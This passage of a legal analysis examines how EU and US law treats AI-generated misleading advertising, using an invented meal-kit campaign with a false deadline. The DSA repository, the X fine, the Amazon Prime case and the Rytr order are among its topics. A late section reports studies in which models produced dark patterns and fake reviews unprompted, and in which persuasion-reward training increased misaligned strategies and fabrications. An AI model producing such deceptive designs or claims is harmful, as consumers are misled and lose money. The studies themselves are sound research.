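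The second view fits the guidelines as a whole better. A large number of victims can help show that a moderate harm is significant, but probably cannot make up for trivial individual losses. The argument from the Act's wording is still serious, and the Court of Justice could accept it. If it did, the vendor would face greater legal risk than its customers, because its system would have caused the full €36 million in losses, while each business would have caused only €3,600.

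The case for prohibition is stronger when the same person loses money repeatedly. If a platform shows someone 20 false deadlines in a year and each costs them €60, they lose €1,200, as much as the borrower pays in interest. The Commission recognises that short-term, reversible effects can become significant when they occur frequently. But each advertiser would see only its own campaign, so an investigator would need the platform's records to find the pattern.

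### Who is liable

Article 5 applies to both providers and deployers, so a vendor must not sell a system that is reasonably likely to behave in a prohibited way, and a business must not use a system for a prohibited practice. The European Commission expects each company to take the precautions it is best placed to take, given its role and control over the system.

For the vendor, these include building in safeguards against foreseeable misuse, excluding prohibited uses in its contracts and explaining what human oversight the system needs. The vendor should act if it learns that a customer is misusing the software, but it does not have to monitor all its customers' activities. In the credit example, the vendor cannot know whether the lender is closing accounts, but it could design the software so that an employee has to confirm any deadline before the message goes out.

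The lender knows whether the deadline is real, so it would struggle to blame the vendor. The vendor's terms would not protect the lender either, because the ban applies to deployers even if their contracts exclude the prohibited use. A platform that switches on its own advertising tool without the advertiser's knowledge could be liable as the provider and probably also as the deployer. Other EU and national liability laws determine whether the borrowers can claim compensation.

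The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a smaller business, the limit is again the lower of the two, so the meal-kit company could be fined up to €2.8 million, compared with €1.2 million for a breach of Article 50.

### Enforcement so far

National authorities enforce the bans in most cases. The Commission's AI Office supervises systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, as well as AI built into very large platforms, as Rijo explains in *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (2026). A developer that sells a marketing tool based on its own language model would therefore answer to the AI Office. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists financial institutions among the exceptions, so some lenders' systems may remain under national supervision.

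Rijo reports that draft rules published in October 2026 would give the Commission five years to impose a fine. Any of six investigative steps would restart that period, up to a limit of ten years. This could help in advertising cases, where reconstructing who saw what may take a long time.

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but sources disagree about when enforcement became possible. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* gives August 2025 as the date for national authorities, whereas the European Commission said in its May 2026 report that the enforcement rules would apply only from 2 August 2026. Member states were still designating authorities when that report came out, so there can have been little enforcement before August 2026.

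No Article 5 case about advertising appears to be public as of early December 2026. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on a test that did not concern advertising. The absence of cases is weak evidence that advertisers are complying, since by the Commission's dates authorities have had only four months to act.

For its 2026 report, the European Commission examined 3,791 AI incidents recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. About a fifth were related closely enough to the practices banned by Article 5 to need further assessment. The Commission concluded that the existing bans cover the most harmful AI-enabled dark patterns, which are interface designs that lead people into choices they would not otherwise make, but said it would keep monitoring these designs. The incident database draws mostly on media reports, so it is unlikely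 to include many small losses, such as €60 spent because of a false deadline.

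## Advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act

The advertising rules in the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, apply even if nobody suffers significant harm, unlike the AI Act's ban on manipulation. Most of them cover any paid advertisement on a platform, whether or not AI wrote it. In the social media version of the meal-kit campaign, the platform must give viewers some information about the advertisement, and on the largest platforms anyone can look up the advertisement afterwards. Neither rule applies to the email version.

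### Which services and messages the Act covers

An online platform stores information that its users supply and makes it available to the public at their request, as social networks and marketplaces do. Email falls outside this definition because people use it to communicate with "a finite number of persons determined by the sender", according to the text of the Act published by the Council of the European Union. Even an email to 100,000 lapsed subscribers is outside the definition, because the meal-kit company chooses who receives it. Notifications from the company's own app are also outside it, because the company would be sending its own messages, not hosting other people's.

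The most demanding rules apply only to very large online platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and have been formally designated by the European Commission. People count as active users of a platform if they have been exposed to information on it, so someone who scrolls past an ad without typing or clicking anything is included. Article 50(1) of the AI Act, by contrast, applies only to two-way exchanges.

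The DSA defines an advertisement as information designed to promote someone's message, commercial or non-commercial, which a platform presents in return for payment specifically for promoting it. The definition applies whoever wrote the text, including the advertiser's staff or the platform's own AI tool.

If the meal-kit company posts the false deadline on its own page for free, the post is not an advertisement under the Act. A video by an influencer whom the company pays is not one either, unless someone also pays the platform to promote it. Platforms must let users declare that such posts are commercial and must then mark them for viewers, but the marking depends on users making the declaration.

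### What viewers learn, and whom platforms may not profile

Article 26 requires all but the smallest platforms to label each advertisement as such and tell the viewer on whose behalf it appears and, if someone else paid for it, who did. Platforms must also give "meaningful information" about the main parameters that determined who would see the advertisement and, where possible, explain how to change them.

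A lapsed subscriber might learn from this that they saw the advertisement because the meal-kit company wanted to reach people aged 25 to 45 who like cooking. The platform does not have to disclose that it tested 40 lines and chose this one because it got the most clicks.

The duty to disclose is less clear when the delivery system picks people because it predicts they will respond to deadlines. That prediction helps determine who sees the ad, so it should arguably count as a main parameter. But a platform might prefer a vaguer explanation, such as "your activity on our apps", and the Act does not specify how much detail is enough.

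Article 26(3) of the DSA also bans platforms from targeting ads by profiling people with sensitive data, such as data about their health, religion or political opinions. A meal-kit company with a range for diabetics, for example, could not have a platform use health data to show them its ads.

Article 28(2) bans advertising based on profiling when the platform is reasonably certain that the viewer is under 18. The platform could still show the meal-kit advertisement next to a cooking video that a 15-year-old is watching, but it could not choose the advertisement based on the child's earlier clicks. The ban is much easier to enforce than the AI Act's ban on exploiting children's vulnerabilities, because nobody has to prove distorted behaviour or significant harm. Its main weakness is that platforms do not have to collect extra data to establish a user's age, so a child who registered as an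 adult may still receive profiled advertisements.

Article 25 probably does not help much against the false deadline. It prohibits platforms from designing or operating their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, but the deception here is in an advertiser's message. Article 25 also excludes practices that the EU's directive on unfair commercial practices or its data protection law already covers, and the directive clearly covers a business that misleads consumers about a deadline.

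### Who answers for a line that the platform wrote

Platforms are generally not liable for illegal content that users store on them if they do not know about it, or if they act quickly once they do. A misleading advertisement can be illegal content, because the DSA's definition includes services sold in breach of consumer law. Platforms have no general duty to monitor what they host, but anyone can report the false deadline. A report counts as giving the platform knowledge only if a diligent platform could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. That would be difficult here, since nothing in the advertisement shows whether the company is really closing accounts.

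This protection was designed for content that someone else provides. Under Recital 18 of the Act, it should not cover information that comes from the platform itself, or cases where the platform's active role gives it knowledge of the content or control over it. If a platform's tool added "Your account closes tonight" without the company's knowledge, the platform would struggle to argue that it was only storing the company's words.

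The advertiser's agreement to automatic changes would help the platform more if the tool had only shortened a sentence than if it had invented a deadline. Losing the protection would remove the platform's easiest defence, but would not by itself make the platform liable, because other EU or national law decides liability.

### What the public repository contains

Article 39 requires very large platforms and search engines to keep a public, searchable ad repository. Each ad must stay in the repository while it is running and for one year after it last appears. People must be able to search by several criteria at once, and researchers must be able to retrieve data automatically through an application programming interface (API).

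The table shows where to find information about each version of the meal-kit campaign, assuming the social media version runs on a very large platform.

| Information | Email version | Social media version |
|---|---|---|
| Text and images that people saw | Recipients' inboxes and the company's records | Repository |
| Who advertised and who paid | Usually only the sender's name, in the email | Repository |
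| Dates of the campaign | Company's records | Repository |
| Groups the company chose to include or exclude | Company's records | Repository (main parameters only) |
| Number of people reached | Company's records | Repository (total, and by country for targeted groups) |
| Variants that ran but lost the test | Some inboxes, and the company's records if it kept them | Repository, with nothing to show that they lost |
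| Drafts that nobody outside saw | Company's or vendor's records, if kept | Platform's records, if kept |
| Optimisation objective | Company's and vendor's records | Company's and platform's records |
| Clicks and purchases | Company's and vendor's records | Company's and platform's records |
| Whether a model wrote the text | Company's and vendor's records | Platform's records, if its tool wrote the text |

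The repository therefore records what the public saw but little about how the pipeline produced it. The entry for the ad with the false deadline would show that the company ran it, when, and to how many people, but not whether an employee or a model invented the deadline. The machine-readable marks that the AI Act requires might help, but only if the repository's copy preserves them.

#### Targeting, delivery and results

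Article 39 requires repositories to list the groups that an advertisement was "intended" to reach. This worked well when advertisers chose their audiences in detail. In an automated campaign, the meal-kit company may specify only a country and let the platform's delivery system choose who sees the ad. The targeting field would then contain little information, even if the platform showed the false deadline mostly to people who respond to deadlines. Under Recital 95, repositories should include delivery criteria as well as targeting criteria, but the list of required fields in Article 39 does not clearly include delivery criteria.

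Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to keep a public repository of their advertisements, but not to disclose how successful each advertisement was. Amazon challenged its designation as a very large platform, partly because it objected to the repository. It argued that competitors could copy advertisers' strategies, and that giving the information to researchers and authorities would be enough. In *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), the EU's General Court rejected both arguments, reasoning that consumers, journalists and consumer associations also use the information to check advertisements. But the court found the duty proportionate partly because platforms do not have to disclose an advertisement's success, which Amazon considered the most commercially sensitive information. A future law that added click rates to the repository would therefore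 need a new justification.

Reach figures can reveal some of this anyway. If a platform divided an advertisement's audience in the same proportions as the earlier adaptive test divided its first 12,000 emails, and listed the variants separately, the repository would show a reach of about 10,200 people for the version with the false deadline and 1,800 for the plain version. An outsider could guess which version the system favored but could not be sure why, since the company might simply have spent more on it.

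#### Advertisements with many versions

The guess works only if each variant of an advertisement has its own entry in the repository. Suppose the platform combines five headlines, four photographs and two descriptions differently for different viewers, which gives 5 × 4 × 2 = 40 possible advertisements. If only one headline contains the false deadline, and the repository shows one advertisement chosen at random as an example, there is an 80% chance that the example leaves out the deadline.

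Public documentation does not make clear how the main repositories display automatically generated variants, and no published audit appears to have tested this. The Act's wording supports recording each version that people saw, because Article 39 requires repositories to include "the content of the advertisement" and platforms to make reasonable efforts to keep the information accurate and complete. A platform could argue that the 40 combinations are one advertisement with interchangeable parts. Listing all the parts would be a reasonable compromise for checking claims, but it would not show which combinations ran or how many people saw each one. The Commission could resolve this in guidelines, which the Act allows it to issue, on how repositories should be organised.

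Text generated for a single viewer creates a further difficulty, because repositories must not contain personal data about the people who saw an advertisement. A platform would have to remove the name from "Anna, your account closes tonight" before publishing the text. That is easy, but a message built around someone's recent purchases might be unrecognisable once the personal data is removed.

#### Advertisements that the platform removes

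If a platform takes down an advertisement because it is allegedly illegal or breaks the platform's rules, the repository must not show its content, the advertiser or the payer. It shows the reasons for the removal instead, along with the dates, targeting and reach. This avoids exposing more people to a scam, but it also prevents the public from using the repository to read a removed advertisement, such as one with a false deadline, or find out who ran it. A consumer association checking whether the same company had used false deadlines before would have to ask the platform or an authority.

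### Risk assessments, audits and access to data

Other parts of the Act give regulators access to several records that are missing from the repository. Article 40 lets the Commission and the responsible national regulator, called the Digital Services Coordinator, demand the data they need to check whether a very large platform complies with the Act. They can also require the platform to explain how its algorithms work and how it tests them. The Act's recitals mention data about the testing of advertising systems. A regulator could therefore ask what the delivery system was optimising for and how the 40 variants performed, as long as the purpose was to check compliance with the Act.

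Under Article 40(12), researchers can get data that is already publicly accessible on the platform. Under Article 40(4), they can apply for non-public data, but a Digital Services Coordinator must first vet them and their project. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. If a request would expose trade secrets, the platform can ask for changes, but it must propose another way of providing suitable data.

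The research must also concern systemic risks in the EU or what platforms do about them. A study of how often a platform's generative tools invent deadlines, and whether ad delivery favours those advertisements, would probably qualify, because the Act lists consumer protection among the rights covered by systemic risk. Investigating one misleading meal-kit advertisement would not be enough. Neither route gives access to the email vendor's records, however many businesses use its software.

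Very large platforms must assess such risks under Article 34 at least once a year and before they introduce a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider their systems for selecting and presenting advertisements. Article 35 requires them to take reasonable and effective measures against the risks, which can include changing the advertising system or marking deepfakes prominently. Marking deepfakes could partly make up for the lack of a duty under the AI Act for platforms to label content made by others that they only distribute.

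A generative advertising tool could need a risk assessment before launch. The closest comparison is the Commission's investigation of Grok, the AI tool built into the social network X. *Overview of the Latest Developments Under the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that the Commission opened the investigation in January 2026 and is examining, among other things, whether X assessed the risks before deploying Grok's features. That case concerns sexual images and other illegal content, which are more serious than false deadlines. The European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the national regulators, has also stressed that systemic risks concern a platform's design and large-scale effects rather than individual items. A platform could accept both points and still conclude that its text tool poses no critical risk.

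Independent auditors check that conclusion once a year under Article 37. Platforms must give them access to all relevant data, and their opinion on each duty is positive, positive with comments, or negative. Platforms must publish the audit report, with confidential parts removed, and explain any decision not to follow its recommendations. The platform chooses and pays the auditor, but the fee cannot depend on the result. The same firm cannot audit a platform for more than ten consecutive years.

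Passing an audit does not protect a platform from enforcement. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), which fined X, lists in its contents an argument by X about the conclusions of its independent audit. The Commission considered this argument but still found X's advertising repository in breach.

### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA, the first fine under the Act. X's blue tick misled users about whose identity it had verified (Article 25), its ad repository was inadequate (Article 39), and it obstructed researchers' access to public data (Article 40(12)). The Commission took into account the nature, gravity and duration of the infringements, but public accounts of the case generally give only the total fine, not the amount attributable to the ad repository.

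X's advertising repository had basic faults. According to *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026), its search form required users to specify one EU country, one advertiser and a period of time. Users could not search by an advertisement's content, who paid for it or how it was targeted. To find the meal-kit company's "Your account closes tonight" advertisement, a researcher would already have had to suspect the company.

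Each search also took at least 3 minutes and 20 seconds, even if the result was empty, because the tool made the user's browser check for the finished report 100 times at two-second intervals. Checking one advertiser in all 27 EU countries would have taken 27 × 200 seconds, or an hour and a half. Checking 1,000 advertisers would have taken 1,500 hours. An API should have made these searches unnecessary, but it returned an error message, even to users who paid for access.

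A French research institute found that the repository contained only 58% of the advertisements that X had shown to a sample of French users in 2023 and 2024, and the Commission's research supported the finding. The missing advertisements had probably disappeared when the advertisers' accounts were suspended or deleted. If so, the gaps are probably worst for dishonest advertisers, who have the most reason to abandon their accounts. The institute could detect the gaps only because it had its own record of what people had seen.

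The Commission took almost two years to decide the case after opening proceedings in December 2023, but a platform has to keep an advertisement in its repository for only one year after it last ran. A platform could therefore lawfully delete the advertisements that prompted an investigation before the investigation ended, and they would be unavailable as evidence unless an authority had already obtained copies.

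X later proposed improvements, including better search, faster responses, more information about each advertisement and a working API. In July 2026, the European Commission announced that X had six months to carry them out, followed by an independent audit (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission accepted the plan after clarifying several points, although the Board for Digital Services had found it insufficient overall, mainly because of weaknesses in the proposed audit. The deadline is in mid-January 2027, more than a year after the fine.

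X and its owner, Elon Musk, have asked the General Court to annul the decision. On 24 September 2026 the US government applied to support them, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States Files Request to Intervene in Case Brought by X Corp* (2026). The government's main objection is that the Commission held Musk personally and several of his companies liable together with X's Irish subsidiary. Cook and Chan (2026) reported in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that the Commission says it has "a lot of evidence" and is ready to defend the fine. No judgment appears to be public as of early December. If X won only on the question of who can be fined, the ruling would do little to clarify what a repository has to contain.

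### TikTok's commitments

The Commission had also found, provisionally, that TikTok's repository did not let the public search properly for advertisements. TikTok avoided a fine by making binding commitments, which the Commission accepted on the same day that it fined X. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act* gives the main terms:

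- TikTok will show the full content of each advertisement as it appears in users' feeds, including the web addresses it links to.
- Information will be available within 24 hours.
- The repository will include the targeting criteria that advertisers selected, and the gender, age group and country of the people reached, in aggregate form.
- Users will get more search options and filters.

The information about age and gender goes beyond the fields Article 39 lists, and it is particularly useful for automated campaigns. If the meal-kit company asked TikTok to reach all adults in France and the ad with the false deadline mainly reached people over 65, the repository should show that. It would still not show whether the system favored older people because they were more likely to click on ads with deadlines or because they were cheaper to reach.

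TikTok's promise to show advertisements as they appear in users' feeds also supports the view that each version should be recorded. The published summary does not say how TikTok will handle an advertisement that its software assembles into dozens of versions.

TikTok's deadlines ranged from two to 12 months, so the last should expire about now. The commitments bind the company for five years, according to MLex's *TikTok’s commitments under DSA published in EU’s Official Journal* (2026). They may be the quicker remedy, since TikTok agreed to a fuller repository on the same day that X's dispute with the Commission entered a new stage. But they apply only to TikTok, and other platforms can argue that they only have to provide what the Act lists.

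### Extra rules for political advertising

Regulation (EU) 2024/900 has also applied to political advertisements since October 2025. It covers political messages in any medium, so it can cover a paid email campaign for a party even though the DSA's advertising rules do not apply to email. Each advertisement must carry a label that identifies the sponsor and leads to a notice that gives details such as how much the sponsor paid and which election the advertisement concerns. The regulation also provides for a single European repository of online political advertisements.

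The political advertising regulation has stricter rules on personal data than the DSA. Online political advertisers may target people only with data those people provided themselves and explicitly agreed to have used for political advertising. The same conditions apply to ad delivery, which the regulation treats as a separate technique from the advertiser's targeting. People must also be able to find out whether an AI system targeted or delivered the advertisement, a disclosure the DSA does not require for the meal-kit campaign.

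An exception covers newsletters that parties send to their members and subscribers, provided the party does not use personal data to select who gets which message. A party that used each subscriber's past clicks to choose between 40 slogans probably would not qualify.

Google responded by announcing in November 2024 that it would stop carrying political advertisements in the EU before the regulation took full effect, and Meta made a similar announcement in July 2025. Google objected that the definition of political advertising was too broad to apply reliably at scale, and Meta cited legal uncertainty and operational difficulties. Their withdrawal removed a large amount of microtargeted political advertising, which many supporters of the law had wanted to restrict. It also deprived small parties and campaign groups of a cheap way to reach voters and left researchers with fewer declared advertisements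 to study. Campaigns can still publish unpaid posts on both companies' platforms, where recommender systems determine who sees them and the companies don't have to list them in an ad repository.

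## Deception, dark patterns and tool suppliers under US law

The United States has no federal counterpart to the EU's AI Act or Digital Services Act. Its main rule on advertising is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces it. Section 5 applies to emails as well as advertisements on platforms, whether an employee or a model wrote them.

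### Deception and unfairness

A message is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they choose or do. Leaving something out can also be deceptive. The FTC does not have to prove that the message deceived a particular person. Andrew Ferguson, who became the agency's chairman in 2025, explained this in a dissent published with the FTC's *Rytr LLC; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2024).

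The meal-kit company's line "Your account closes tonight" is almost certainly deceptive. It is false, a lapsed subscriber has no reason to doubt it, and it gives people a reason to act at once. The company's own adaptive test would help prove that the claim was material, because the line raised clicks from 2% to 3%. Deception does not require intent, so the company could not defend itself by showing that no employee had asked for a deadline. In the social media version, the company would have a better argument if the platform's tool added the line without the company's knowledge, because it could say that the platform made the claim.

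A practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. Recipients of the meal-kit email cannot easily avoid the harm because nothing in the message suggests that the deadline is invented. A false deadline also has no benefits that could outweigh the harm.

The remaining question is whether the injury is substantial. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to many people can be enough, whereas the AI Act's ban on manipulation probably requires significant harm to individuals. The meal-kit campaign costs its extra subscribers €3,600, which is very little for a federal case, but €36 million across 10,000 businesses would be much harder to dismiss.

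Neither test restricts the optimisation. The variant that truthfully announces a lower delivery fee is lawful even if software chose it from 40 drafts because of its click rate and nobody tells the recipients this.

Violating Section 5 alone also has limited financial consequences. The FTC generally cannot obtain a civil penalty for a first violation, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that the agency could not get refunds through the route it had used most often. The FTC is therefore in a stronger position when a more specific law also applies.

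### Subscriptions and the Amazon Prime case

The more specific law for subscriptions sold online is the Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 (ROSCA). It covers sales in which the seller treats a customer's silence as agreement to keep paying. The seller must clearly disclose the material terms before taking billing details, get the customer's express informed consent before charging them, and provide a simple way to stop the charges.

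If the meal-kit subscription renews every week, ROSCA covers the page that people reach after clicking on the email. Even if the email is truthful, that page could violate ROSCA by asking for a card number before mentioning the weekly renewal.

Neither the FTC Act nor ROSCA makes dark patterns a separate offence, so the FTC has to show that a design is deceptive or unfair, or that it breaks one of ROSCA's requirements. These rules apply to any company's website, whereas Article 25 of the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms.

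The FTC's largest case of this kind concerned Prime, Amazon's paid membership. In June 2023 the agency sued Amazon, alleging that it had enrolled millions of people without their consent and knowingly made it difficult to cancel. Popular Science's *Amazon tricked millions into renewing Prime subscriptions, FTC lawsuit claims* describes a purchase button that often did not make clear that it also started a subscription. GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, reports in *A Prime Example of Dark Patterns* that the FTC also objected to colours and shading that steered people towards one choice. To cancel, members had to get through a process that Amazon called "Iliad", after Homer's epic.

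#### What Amazon's managers knew

Internal documents were central to the FTC's allegations. The FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023) alleges that Amazon's leaders slowed or rejected changes that would have simplified Iliad because those changes hurt the company's "bottom line". Value Added Resource's *FTC Takes Aim At Amazon Prime Subscription & Cancellation Practices* quotes a passage about a meeting where participants discussed replacing the sign-up page's link for declining Prime with a button, which customers would be less likely to overlook. An executive eventually vetoed any change that would reduce enrolment and told staff to improve the page only "while not hurting signups".

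According to a draft memo that the FTC also cited, Amazon had decided against "clarifying" enrolment because this would cause a "shock" to business performance. A company normally has to test the clearer page to predict such an effect with any confidence. It can use the results to make its decision, but they can also become evidence against it later.

The court decided part of the case on 17 September 2025, before the trial. It found that Amazon had broken ROSCA by taking billing details before disclosing all the material terms of Prime, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Stipulated Final Order* (2025). It also found that two of the executives had the authority to control the sign-up and cancellation pages.

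Amazon settled on 25 September, two days after opening arguments began. Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) reported that neither the company nor the executives admitted guilt. Amazon said it works "incredibly hard" to make it simple to sign up for or cancel Prime.

#### Money and design changes

Amazon agreed to pay a $1 billion civil penalty and put $1.5 billion into a refund fund. The FTC estimated that 35 million people were affected, so the fund averages about $43 per person. A loss of that size would probably be too small to fall under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, but under US law it contributed to the largest civil penalty ever for breaking an FTC rule.

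Amazon had to refund up to $51 in fees automatically to people who had joined Prime through one of the disputed pages and then used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. People who had used up to ten benefits could submit a claim, including those who had tried and failed to cancel. The refund scheme did not require anyone to prove that they had joined by accident. Any money left over returns to Amazon.

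The order also requires changes to the pages themselves.

| Part of the process | What the order requires |
|---|---|
| Button for joining | It must mention Prime, as in "Join Prime" |
| Duplicate sign-up button | Amazon must remove it |
| Option to decline | It must be clear, and cannot say "No thanks, I don't want free shipping" |
| Price and renewal | Both must appear on the sign-up page, with "renews" or a similar word |
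| Cancellation | It must be simple and available through the same medium as sign-up |

A reviewer could check most of these requirements by looking at the pages, without seeing internal emails. The independent supervisor that Amazon has to pay for oversees the refunds, not these requirements.

### Models that produce dark patterns without being told to

A company that uses a model to build its sign-up page could end up with similar designs even if nobody there rejected a clearer one. In *Create a Fear of Missing Out* (Krauß, McGill and colleagues, 2024), 20 people used ChatGPT to create web pages for an invented shoe shop. They had to keep their requests neutral, such as asking it to increase newsletter sign-ups. All 20 websites contained at least one dark pattern, and the average was five.

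The patterns included countdown timers, limited-time offers and fake customer reviews. ChatGPT gave only one disclaimer in all the conversations, and only four participants expressed concern when the researchers asked them to reflect on the results. The participants had asked ChatGPT to help increase sales or sign-ups, so the study doesn't show what the model would have done without a commercial goal.

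In *Deception at Scale*, Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) had four models produce 1,080 parts of online shops, such as search panels, deal banners and membership pages. When the instructions stated no goal, 52.5% of the parts contained at least one dark pattern. Instructions to maximise sales and similar measures raised the share to 68.3%. With instructions to follow usability principles, the share was 46.7%, which was not significantly different from the share with no stated goal.

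Dark patterns were most common in the parts of a shop used for promotions and subscriptions. They appeared in all 72 deal banners, 95.8% of the membership sign-up forms and 81.9% of the membership cancellation forms. Some cancellation forms only let users pause their membership, which resembles the problem in the Amazon case.

These percentages overstate how often the models did something illegal. Almost a third of the 1,061 dark patterns that the reviewers counted were either uses of colour (226), such as a red button meant to create urgency, or omissions of information (114), such as the lack of a privacy policy. A bright button is not deceptive under Section 5 merely because it attracts attention. The reviewers also judged each part of the shop in isolation and used the models' explanations of their designs, which customers would not see.

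The results also don't show that models design worse pages than people. Krauß and colleagues cite an earlier study that found dark patterns on at least 11.1% of 11,000 shopping websites, but that study counted dark patterns differently. The models in both experiments are now old, and newer ones may do better.

Protective instructions had mixed results. Chen and colleagues asked two of the models to respect a list of human values, including privacy and informed consent. The number of parts with dark patterns fell from 39 to 28 out of 72. The entire drop came from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 22 to 11, while DeepSeek-V3 stayed at 17. Overall, the differences between the sets of instructions were not statistically significant. A company would be unwise to rely on such an instruction without checking the finished page.

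### Proving a case without a memo

Suppose the meal-kit company uses a model to design 40 versions of its sign-up page and an adaptive test to select the one that brings in the most subscriptions. The winning page mentions the weekly renewal only in small grey type. No executive has rejected a clearer page, and there may be no written discussion of the design.

The FTC could still win without the missing documents. Neither Section 5 test requires intent, and the ROSCA violation the court found in the Amazon case concerned the order in which customers saw the terms and gave their billing details.

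Knowledge matters more for the penalty and for personal liability. The FTC can obtain a civil penalty like the one Amazon paid only if the company knew its conduct was unlawful, or if the circumstances fairly imply that it knew. A manager is liable for a company's violation only if they had some knowledge of the practice and either took part in it or had authority to control it. If a model produced the design and software selected it, the FTC might still get the page changed but find it harder to obtain a large penalty or hold a manager responsible.

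The test results could provide some of the missing evidence. The following figures are also invented. The company shows each of two pages to 10,000 people.

| | Clear page | Page with the renewal in small type |
|---|---|---|
| Subscriptions | 500 | 800 |
| Cancellations right after the second charge | 50 | 330 |
| Subscribers who remain | 450 | 470 |

The second page brings 300 more subscriptions, but also 280 more cancellations from people who have just seen a second charge. Most of the extra customers probably did not realise the subscription would renew. A test that counts only subscriptions would still favour this page. If managers see the cancellations and keep using the page, they know roughly as much as if someone had sent them a memo about the confusion. The Amazon refund scheme similarly treated low use of Prime as a sign that someone had not meant to join.

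Investigators could also examine the prompts, the optimisation objective and any human review. Research can help show that the company should have foreseen the problem. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) trained two small Qwen3 models with a reward that depended only on how far they changed a listener's beliefs. After training, the models used over 25% more misaligned strategies and made more than four times as many fabrications per game.

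This effect is much larger than the one El and Zou found for sales pitches, although it comes from persuasion games, not advertising. A company that rewarded a model only for persuading people would now find it harder to claim that it didn't expect invented facts. The paper notes that a model can also invent facts through hallucination, without any deceptive strategy. The cause affects how to fix the model, but it is irrelevant under Section 5 because the claim misleads the reader either way.

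This approach can fail because a company may not have the evidence. Section 5 does not generally require businesses to save variants that lost in testing, or to record how many customers cancel after seeing each page. A company that counts only clicks may never collect the figures that would reveal the problem.

### When the supplier of a tool is liable

A single vendor's software could produce the same false deadline for thousands of businesses. US law has long allowed suppliers to be held liable, as well as the businesses that send false messages, under a doctrine called "means and instrumentalities" liability. In 1922 the Supreme Court ruled against Winsted Hosiery, a manufacturer that had falsely labelled its clothing as wool. The company argued that the shops buying its products knew the labels were false, but the court held it responsible because it had given the shops the means to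 deceive their customers.

#### The case against Rytr

In September 2024 the FTC applied this idea to Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could draft 43 kinds of text, including emails, product descriptions and customer reviews. For a review, users entered a few keywords and chose a tone, and the tool produced the text, often with specific details unrelated to their input. Twenty-four subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews.

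The FTC accused Rytr of giving its customers the means to deceive people, because the reviews its tool generated would almost certainly be false for anyone who copied and published them. It also alleged that offering the feature was unfair, since it was likely to harm consumers and had little or no legitimate use. Rytr settled, and the final order of December 2024 banned it from selling any service dedicated to generating reviews.

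Two of the five commissioners dissented. Melissa Holyoak wrote that the FTC had no evidence of anyone posting any of the reviews, so the injury was speculative. She also argued that the agency had ignored the benefits of a drafting tool. For example, a dog owner might read a draft review of a shampoo, remember that their pet was shedding more, and add this to the final version. She considered the ban too broad even if Rytr had broken the law.

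Ferguson's dissent focused on the supplier's responsibility, arguing that Rytr had made no misleading statement of its own and that its tool could help people write honest reviews. If possible misuse were enough for liability, he said, makers of pencils and word processors would also be liable. He thought the supplier of a product with both lawful and unlawful uses should be liable only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the customer will use it to deceive. He also warned that punishing the makers of writing tools could threaten free speech.

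#### Why the FTC reversed its decision

The FTC set the Rytr order aside on 22 December 2025. At the time it had only two members, Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025). Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* explains that the decision was the agency's first under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which directed it to review orders that unduly burden AI innovation.

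The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopts the dissents. It recognises at least three situations in which a supplier can be liable: when it provides deceptive marketing material, sells something inherently deceptive, or knows or has reason to know that a customer will break the law with its product. The two commissioners concluded that the complaint against Rytr fit none of them. They also rejected the unfairness claim, because the complaint did not show that injury was likely or that any harm outweighed the tool's benefits.

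The lack of a single published review was a serious gap in the original case. But the reversal gives too little weight to the accounts with more than 10,000 reviews in Rytr's own records. No ordinary customer has that many experiences to describe. The volume alone does not prove that the reviews were published or false, but it was a good reason to find out what those subscribers were doing. A limit on reviews per account would also have addressed Holyoak's concern about honest users better than a complete ban.

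#### What this means for marketing software

The table applies the FTC's 2025 reasoning to some possible suppliers in the meal-kit example.

| What the supplier does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Sells general email software that one customer uses to send a false deadline | Probably not liable |
| Learns that a customer keeps sending false deadlines with its software and does nothing | Possibly liable, because it has reason to know |
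| Provides "Your account closes tonight" as a ready-made template, whatever the customer's plans | Possibly liable for deceptive marketing material |
| Sells a tool whose only function is to create fake deadlines | Probably liable, because the product is inherently deceptive |
| Writes the line and publishes it without the advertiser's knowledge, as a platform could | Possibly liable for its own deceptive claim |

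The original email version is harder to classify than the first row suggests, because the vendor's tool, not the customer, invented the false deadline. The FTC stressed that the Rytr complaint had not accused the company of creating deceptive marketing material itself. An email vendor whose model invented a deadline that reached 100,000 people would be closer to having done so. The vendor could reply that the customer chose to send the email, much as Holyoak pointed out that Rytr's users decided whether to post a review. This defence is reasonable if an employee read the drafts, but weak if the software sent them automatically.

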